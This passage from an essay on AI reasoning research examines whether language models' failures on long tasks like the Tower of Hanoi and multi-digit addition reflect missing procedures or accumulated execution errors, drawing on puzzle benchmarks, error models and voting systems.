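*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − ε)*s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*(1 − *s*ₙ₋₁).

The first term covers values that were right and stayed right, and the second covers wrong values that became right by chance. As *n* grows, the bound falls exponentially towards *c*/(*c* + ε). With ε at 1% and *c* at 0.1%, the chance of success is at most 39% after 100 steps and eventually at most about 9%.

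The algebra is sound, but it doesn't show whether models match patterns. Dziri and colleagues note that it applies to any system that estimates each step well but imperfectly, including a person doing long multiplication. It also assumes a fixed error rate and that a system recovers from errors only by luck. A model that rereads and corrects its work does not fit that assumption, and developers soon began to train models to do this.

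### Four puzzles

The dispute became much more public in June 2025, when a group at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The group tested *reasoning models*, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write long intermediate text before answering. The tests used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
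|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space, without moving backwards | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
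| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks from two stacks into a given order | Roughly proportional to *n* |

The Tower of Hanoi has a short recursive solution. To move *n* disks, move the *n* − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning. A simulator checked every move. Solutions could be longer than necessary, but one illegal move counted as failure. On easy puzzles the reasoning versions did no better than the ordinary ones and sometimes did worse. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones both versions scored close to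 zero.

The collapse began at seven or eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine disks. The collapse could come much sooner on the other puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves, but could not solve the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seldom encountered them in training. This is the matching hypothesis again, but nobody outside the companies knows what was in the training text. A simpler explanation is that River Crossing with a small boat takes trial and error, while someone who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi never has to search for a move.

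### Output limits

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of it, and Lawsen later said it was meant as satire. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, points out that it nevertheless raised real problems with the Apple paper, so its arguments still need answers.

One objection is that the models failed because they reached their token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. The objection is right for 13 disks or more, and Shojaee and colleagues have removed those sizes. The result for 12 disks is also doubtful, because the prompt asked for the complete list of moves in both the reasoning and the answer, and two lists would not fit. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, as Marcus points out in *Seven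 replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit.

Lawsen's fallback argument is that models stop early because they judge the list of moves too long; one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That would explain unfinished lists, but not illegal moves. The first wrong move typically came around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks, and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight.

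The fall in reasoning effort fits Lawsen's account better. The models wrote more as the puzzles grew, then began to write less near the point of collapse, although they were mostly far below the length limit. This shows only that the models did not work through the whole solution, not that they had reached the fundamental limit on reasoning that Shojaee and colleagues infer. They may have stopped because they lacked a method, or they may have had one and stopped without writing it out.

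Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection about output length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, continuing each time from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. The experiment was small, with one model and ten trials per size, but it makes output length an unlikely explanation for the failures at eight disks. Accumulated mistakes remain a possible explanation, because a run still needed all 255 moves to be right.

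They also had two copies of the model take turns. This worked less well, with problems starting at four disks. The pair mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress, even though anyone who knows the method can work out the next move from the position alone. The same model did better by itself, so the arrangement must be partly responsible.

Other critics blamed the failures on the randomness with which models usually pick each token. Shojaee and colleagues turned this randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, which then collapsed at eight disks, one fewer than before. So randomness was not the main cause. A model can still make mistakes without it if the most probable token is wrong.

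They also observed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten, a finding that deserves more attention. In the standard Tower of Hanoi solution, the first 1,023 moves for 12 disks are exactly the moves for ten. A model that ran this procedure with a fixed chance of error on each move should do equally well on both up to that point. Single runs vary a lot, so the difference is suggestive at most, but it is the kind of evidence needed to support the pattern-matching view.

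### River crossings with no solution

The objection to the River Crossing test is fully correct. The original study included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution, and counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these puzzles, but maintain that the finding stands because the models already failed with three pairs.

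Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with the small puzzles that use a two-person boat. The failure at three pairs was therefore a weakness of the models in the original study, not of reasoning models in general. Gemini also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but these require only a simple loop. Two pairs cross and one pair returns, and this repeats until everyone is across after 197 crossings. The hard cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, where few sequences of crossings work.

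Still, the same model could repeat a loop for nearly 200 moves but could not complete the 255 moves of an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. Length alone can't explain the difference. Every round trip in the loop is the same, whereas each Hanoi move depends on where all the disks are.

### Supplying the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, but the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. Mirzadeh told Marcus that the model only had to follow the steps. Many readers considered this collapse the most damaging result in the paper.

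The Tower of Hanoi method very likely appeared many times in the models' training data, so supplying it again may have added no information. Shojaee and colleagues answer that Checker Jumping is less familiar and gave the same result. But the method they supplied for it is a trial-and-error search that tries each possible move and backs out of dead ends, which is nearly as much work as solving the puzzle unaided. *LEAD* (2026) has a better design, with the optimal strategy for both puzzles in the prompt and a written position after every move. This separates badly chosen moves from mistakes in tracking the pieces.

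The Hanoi result holds despite this criticism. These models had the right instructions and enough room to finish, but could not follow the instructions for 255 moves. The failure was in execution, and it doesn't establish that the models were matching fragments.

### Writing a program instead

Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a program that prints the 32,767-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models did very well and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a firm success rate. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the researcher Lawrence Chan likewise objected that models can solve such problems by other means, such as generating code.

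Marcus and the Apple group both reply with the example of a mathematics exam. A teacher who sets an integral already knows the answer, and a student who gets it from software has missed the point. I think the reply is fair but incomplete.

A program that correctly solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks states the general procedure, so a model that can write one contains the procedure at least in the sense that a textbook does. The model may have memorised the program, however, since solutions to this puzzle are widely available online. A correct program for an unpublished puzzle would be better evidence that a model can work out a general procedure.

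### What Marcus defends

Marcus partly accepts several of the objections. He calls it a real weakness in the paper's argument that many people also fail with eight disks. But he answers that people invented computers precisely to do long, tedious calculations without error, so a machine that fails where people fail is a step backwards. He adds that success with six disks creates an illusion of mastery, because it gives users no sign that the model will collapse at eight. He accepts that a larger model may do better, but says nobody can know in advance which model is large enough for which problem.

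These are good reasons not to trust the models of 2025 with long calculations, whatever causes the errors. They give less support to the claim that the models rely on pattern matching. A person who loses track of an eight-disk tower may still know the method, so the comparison with people is a reason not to infer from the collapse alone that the models lack a procedure. Willison (2025) was less impressed by the paper and saw it as a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose failings in language models.

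### Later models on the same puzzles

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. Across the puzzles, accuracy was high at small sizes and then dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%. Only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview remained stable on River Crossing as it grew, and newer models have since replaced both. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and a model that did well on one kind of puzzle did not necessarily do well on another.

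Utsho and colleagues infer that the models rely on brittle heuristics, because real algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually. Their own formula for long answers with independent errors, given earlier, undermines this inference. At 99% accuracy per move, it gives a success rate of 73% for five disks, 28% for seven and 0.6% for nine. A fixed error rate per move would therefore produce a sudden collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that an account of this kind fits well, even when the disks' labels are shuffled.

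A system that uses language models, rather than a single model working alone, has solved the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzle so far, which has 20 disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes the system, MAKER, which completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake in November 2025.

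## Telling a missing procedure from errors in carrying it out

A model that gets one Tower of Hanoi move in a thousand wrong will almost certainly fail somewhere in a million moves, even if it has the right method. A model with no method will also fail, so both score zero. We can still tell them apart by how fast their errors increase with length, where the errors occur, and whether they recur when the model tries the same step again.

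### Independent errors

The simplest account of slips applies the earlier formula for long answers to steps. If each step is right with probability *p* and the model never corrects a mistake, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the length at which it succeeds half the time:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
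| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step matter more than they seem to. A rise from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a one-step test, but it lets the model handle tasks ten times as long. An eight-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 255 moves, so a model needs 99.73% accuracy per move for an even chance of solving it. Even with the right method and a very low error rate, a model could fail.

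The formula also limits how much error slips can explain, because it predicts accuracy at every greater length from accuracy on one step. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models random lists of statements that two variables are equal, then asked whether a particular pair of variables must be equal. Answering without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong about 4.4% of the time when a single statement contained the answer. Independent errors at that rate would make it wrong about 9% of the time on chains of two statements and 13% on chains of three, but it was wrong 58% and 85% of the time.

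Guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right, so an error rate of 85% means the model was consistently wrong. It probably called two variables different whenever no statement linked them directly. When it answers directly, the model has no method for following a chain. With thinking switched on, its error rate never rose above about 1%, even on lists with 144 variables, so it can follow a chain when it writes out its reasoning.

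The older reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was wrong about 0.04% of the time on chains of three and 0.78% on chains of seven. A fixed error rate per step would have given about 0.09% at seven. But long chains tend to occur in sparser lists than short ones, so chain length may not be the only cause of the increase.

### Accuracy after a mistake

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of many five-letter words a whole-number value between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its value and adds it to a running total. If the total is 20 and the next word has the value −30, the model should answer −10.

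The first models tested were Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, which had to answer without writing any intermediate text. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on. This is more surprising because a turn counted as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations, that the text had become too long or that the model's earlier mistakes were affecting its later turns. To tell these explanations apart, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals.

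When the record was entirely correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length explains part of the decline. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect with a correct record. But adding wrong totals to the record lowered accuracy in every non-thinking model, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*.

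Self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes in the record make new ones more likely, doesn't fit the view that a model knows the procedure and occasionally slips. Adding −30 to a wrong total is no harder than adding it to a right one, so a system that carried out the instructions would do both equally well. These models seem partly to continue the kind of text in front of them, including its mistakes. Self-conditioning therefore supports the sceptics more than Sinha and colleagues allow, since they present their results as evidence that long tasks expose failures of execution and not of reasoning.

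Thinking removed the effect. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 with a completely wrong record as with a correct one. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations, or because these models treat each turn afresh, since their thinking did not refer back to earlier totals. Deleting the earlier turns helped models without thinking, which supports the second explanation. Telling a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem.

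In a final test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models all the words at once and searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the accuracy per step that would produce this result if errors were independent.

| Model | Longest list | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 99.95% |
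| Grok 4 | 384 words | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 99.81% |

Without intermediate text, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could not handle more than six words. The reasoning models' implied accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, but their lists differ in length by a factor of 18. All of these models date from 2025. The task is easier than the Tower of Hanoi in one respect, because a model can add the numbers in any order, whereas each disk move depends on the moves before it.

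### Noise that builds up with length

*A model of errors in transformers* gives another reason for accuracy to fall faster than a fixed error rate predicts. Each step of an addition depends on only two digits and a carry, but attention also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens. A longer input has more of these tokens, and their effects add up and push the network's final vector away from the correct one. The network writes the token nearest to this vector, so if the shift is small, it still writes the right token, which removes the error. Once the shift passes a threshold, the network writes a wrong token.

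This leads to a formula for the share of answers that are entirely right. Let *c* be the length of the task, *r* the amount of noise and *q* the number of directions in which the vector can plausibly go wrong. Then

accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2).

Here γ(*s*, *x*) is the integral of *t*^(*s*−1)e^(−*t*) from 0 to *x*, and Γ(*s*) is the same integral taken to infinity. The result is the chance that *q* random errors, each drawn from a bell curve that widens with *c*, together stay below the threshold. For *q* = 2 the formula reduces to

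accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)).

The table uses *r* = 0.0001 and compares this special case with independent errors at a rate chosen to match it at length 100.

| Length | Accumulating noise | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 95.5% |
| 50 | 98.2% | 79.5% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 200 | 22.1% | 40.0% |
| 400 | 6.1% | 16.0% |

When noise accumulates, a model is almost perfect on short inputs and then gets worse quickly as they get longer. Its accuracy curve looks much more like a sudden loss of ability than the curve for independent errors does, even though the model uses the same method at length 200 as at length 50.

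The experimenters tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The tasks included reversing a list, adding binary numbers and multiplying 7,869 by longer and longer numbers. The formula fitted nearly all the results well, whereas assuming independent errors gave a poor fit. For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt explained how to find the disk for each move from the move's number in binary. The fitted curves still fall to about 60% accuracy after roughly 115 moves for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34 for DeepSeek-R1. Since the prompt supplied the algorithm, a missing procedure can't explain the drop in accuracy.

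A good fit does not establish the mechanism, however. Many processes produce a curve that starts flat and then drops, and a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many such curves. The data also do not determine how the noise grows, since a version of the formula with *c* in place of *c*² fits equally well. The paper uses *c*² because it makes the values of *q* easier to interpret.

If attention to irrelevant tokens causes the errors, marking the relevant ones should help. The experimenters prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat each number as a polynomial, which labelled each digit with its place, much like the index hints that help small transformers. According to the fitted curves, the length at which accuracy falls to about 60% rose from roughly 7 digits to 16. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt, it was 11 digits. The new prompt also broke the multiplication into smaller steps,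 so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

The formula failed completely in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro did ordinary addition. The formula assumes that a model uses one method with the same settings at every length, so the failure suggests that Gemini used different methods for different lengths. The experimenters then gave Gemini an explicit algorithm: split both numbers into digits, reverse the lists, pair the digits, add each pair, carry, reverse the result and join the digits. They avoided the word "addition" so that Gemini would not fall back on its usual methods. With this algorithm, Gemini's accuracy followed the formula.

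A system that changes its method with the length of the input does not have one general procedure, even if each method is sound within its range. Here, Gemini could follow a general procedure when given one, but apparently didn't use one by default. A weakness of the new fit is its *q* value of 0.56, which makes little sense as a number of directions.

### Which digits go wrong

Wrong answers are more informative than accuracy curves. Bie and colleagues classified the mistakes in the sums of up to 100 digits described earlier and found two common types.

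A *misalignment* error occurs when the model adds the wrong columns together, as if 4,758 were 47,580. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum produced by shifting one of the numbers by up to ten places. A *close carry* error occurs when a column totals 10 and the model fails to carry, or totals 9 and the model carries. In 4,758 + 2,316, the hundreds column totals 10, so a model that misses this carry writes 6,074 instead of 7,074.

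Misalignments and close carries together account for 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude's mistakes were mostly close carries, while the other two models mostly misaligned the numbers. The size of the shift often matched the way a model groups digits. Gemini usually shifted a number by one place and Claude by three, and Claude's token counts suggest that it groups digits in threes. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which fits the same pattern because such numbers leave no incomplete group. The number of steps alone would not make a 99-digit sum easier than a 98-digit one.

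The models' errors on close carries, where a column's total is near 10, suggest that they estimate each carry instead of doing long addition. A person who adds from the right finds a total of 10 no harder than a total of 13. A model that writes the answer from the left has to judge whether the next column will reach 10 before writing it, and if it estimates that total, it will go wrong mostly at 9 and 10. The prompt asked for just the answer, which may have discouraged the models from writing out their work, though none of the other prompts that Bie and colleagues tried did significantly better.

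Bie and colleagues also tested whether close carry errors are independent. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many a model got right before its first close carry error. For several models, the counts were close to those expected if the chance of error were the same at each close carry. Some models did better on the last close carry than a fixed chance of error would predict.

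Errors that look random across different sums may still come from a wrong rule. The two-column carry rule described earlier always fails on the same sums, but its errors would look scattered in a set of random sums. Only repeating the same sum can distinguish a wrong rule from errors in carrying out a correct one.

### Reconciling the three accounts

These studies seem to disagree about whether the chance of an error is fixed, rises after a mistake (self-conditioning) or rises with length. Part of the disagreement comes from how each study's answers are scored. Under exact match, an answer is wrong after the first mistake unless the model goes back and corrects it, so self-conditioning can't explain why accuracy falls faster than it would if errors were independent. That faster fall requires the chance of a first mistake to rise with length, as it did in Sinha and colleagues' smaller models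 when the record was entirely correct. Self-conditioning matters more in long sessions with many separate answers, where a few early mistakes can make later answers worse.

A fixed chance of error at each carry within a sum is also compatible with noise that grows with the sum's length. The sums with 15 close carries were typically about 75 digits long. A model could make errors at a constant rate per carry in a 75-digit sum and at a much lower constant rate in a 20-digit sum.

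Another possible explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro's irregular results in ordinary addition is that the model uses one method at all lengths but often misaligns the columns. The explicit algorithm has the model write each digit next to its partner, which would prevent most of these errors and could make the results regular again. The two studies do not show whether misalignment or a change of method better explains the results.

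### Trying the same step again

When a model repeats a step, a slip should seldom recur, but a wrong rule should give the same wrong answer each time. The system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* depends on this difference. It uses GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without reasoning, and asks it for only one move at a time. Each prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which goes into the next prompt.

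For each move, the system collects answers until one of them is three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ),

where *k* is the required lead. With *p* at 99.9% and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. With *p* at 99%, a lead of three gives only a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves, but a lead of four gives 99%. The required lead grows only as the logarithm of the number of moves. If *p* is below one half, however, more votes make the result worse.

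The votes have to be about single steps. Voting on complete answers gave Sinha and colleagues only marginal gains.

The preparatory tests for the 20-disk run are the clearest evidence of slips in any of these studies. The experimenters ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and none of the moves it got wrong in one run was also wrong in the other. Its error rate per move stayed roughly the same as they added disks, whereas the accuracy of reasoning models writing out whole solutions collapsed at around eight disks. Individual moves are evidently not much harder in larger puzzles, so the reasoning models probably fail because they have to make so many moves in one continuous text.

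Errors in the full run were not completely independent. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, and badly formatted answers also tended to be wrong. The system discarded both kinds, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The same approach worked much less well on Checker Jumping, the puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides. *LEAD* gave models the optimal strategy and asked for one move at a time. Most moves were almost always right, but at a few positions a model gave a wrong answer more than half the time, so voting selects the wrong move there.

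In most of the errors, the models chose a legal move but wrote down the new position wrongly, typically with one checker too many or too few in a long row of the same colour. Transformers' difficulty in copying long runs of a repeated symbol would explain this. The problem does not arise in the Tower of Hanoi, because every disk has its own number.

The remedy in *LEAD* is to look ahead. If several answers for the next move all agree, the system accepts that move. If they disagree, it prompts the model to write out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the previous one. It keeps only sequences that match the move already made, then takes a vote. The table gives the share of puzzles solved.

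| Checkers of each colour | o4-mini, voting | o4-mini, looking ahead | GPT-5.2, voting | GPT-5.2, looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 76% | 100% | – | – |
| 12 | 16% | 56% | – | – |
| 13 | 0% | 76% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | – | – | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | – | – | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | – | – | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 16 checkers of each colour, which takes 288 moves, but never the one with 15, which takes 255. No fixed rate of slips could produce this result. The failures came from particular positions, which differed between models.

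GPT-5.2 was right only half the time when it started from its hardest position in the 15-checker puzzle, but it got that position right every time when it started two moves earlier. So an error that recurs from one starting point does not show that the model can't do the step at all. It may have a general way to copy a row of checkers that some prompts fail to bring out.

On the 13-checker puzzle, looking ahead took o4-mini about 7 million tokens for 195 moves, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting.

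### Longer thinking

More thinking helps in a different way, by giving the model room for steps it would otherwise have to skip. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, August 2026) reports exact-match scores on 44 combinations of numerical task and number format. The benchmark divides the inputs into shorter and longer ones.

| Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
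| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4% | 85.0% |

The two Gemini rows are the most useful because they differ only in the amount of thinking. With high thinking, the gap between shorter and longer inputs almost disappears. The model received no new information about arithmetic, so most of its extra failures on longer inputs came from too little thinking rather than a missing method. The gain was 28.7 percentage points on calculations and operations on digits, compared with 9.3 on reading, comparing and converting numbers.

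High thinking used 21.3 times as many tokens and made the model slightly worse on shorter inputs. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) also found heavy token use when testing eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The models added well even with little or no reasoning, but they did well at multiplication, division and powers only when they could write at length, using 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation. By comparison, schoolbook multiplication of two 15-digit numbers takes 225 single-digit products. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies and may need fewer tokens.

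### Code, and what counts as the system

A model can avoid most of these errors by writing a program for a computer to run. But Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to a code tool still got some sums wrong, because it either did not use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

Once a program does the work, it is less obvious which system has the procedure. The answer depends on where one draws the boundary.

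| System | Source of the method | What carries out the steps |
|---|---|---|
| A model answering directly | Its weights | One pass through the layers for each token |
| A model writing out its steps | Its weights, or the prompt | Many passes, with the text as memory |
| A model writing a program | The program the model writes | An ordinary computer |
| The 20-disk Tower of Hanoi system | The strategy in the prompt | A model for each move, with a program counting votes |

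Counting a model's written steps as part of the system is the easiest choice to defend. Turing's clerk also needed scratch paper, and a person who does long division on paper still knows how to divide. Kreitner and colleagues call long reasoning and tools "crutches", but their argument is mainly about efficiency and what a model can calculate internally. It does not show that a model with room to write lacks a procedure.

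The 20-disk result is strong evidence that a model can carry out single steps reliably, but it gives little evidence about whether GPT-4.1 mini could solve the puzzle by its own method, because people chose the strategy and divided the task into moves. According to the paper, though, this is the strategy models most often suggest when the prompt leaves it out. A few lines of ordinary code could replace the model in the system and make every move correctly.

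When the model writes a program, the division of labour is reversed. The computer carries out the steps, and would do so equally well for any program, so whatever is specific to the task comes from the model. How well this tests whether the model knows the procedure depends on the task. A general program for the Tower of Hanoi states the whole procedure, though the model may have memorised it. But a program that adds two 100-digit numbers can consist of the two numbers and a plus sign. The programming language then supplies the procedure for addition, and the model has only chosen to use it.

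Outsiders often cannot tell which of these systems they are testing. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators, and the visible reasoning was consistent with this. But the researchers could not rule out that the companies' models used tools without showing it, so they treated those models' scores as an upper limit on what the networks can calculate without help.
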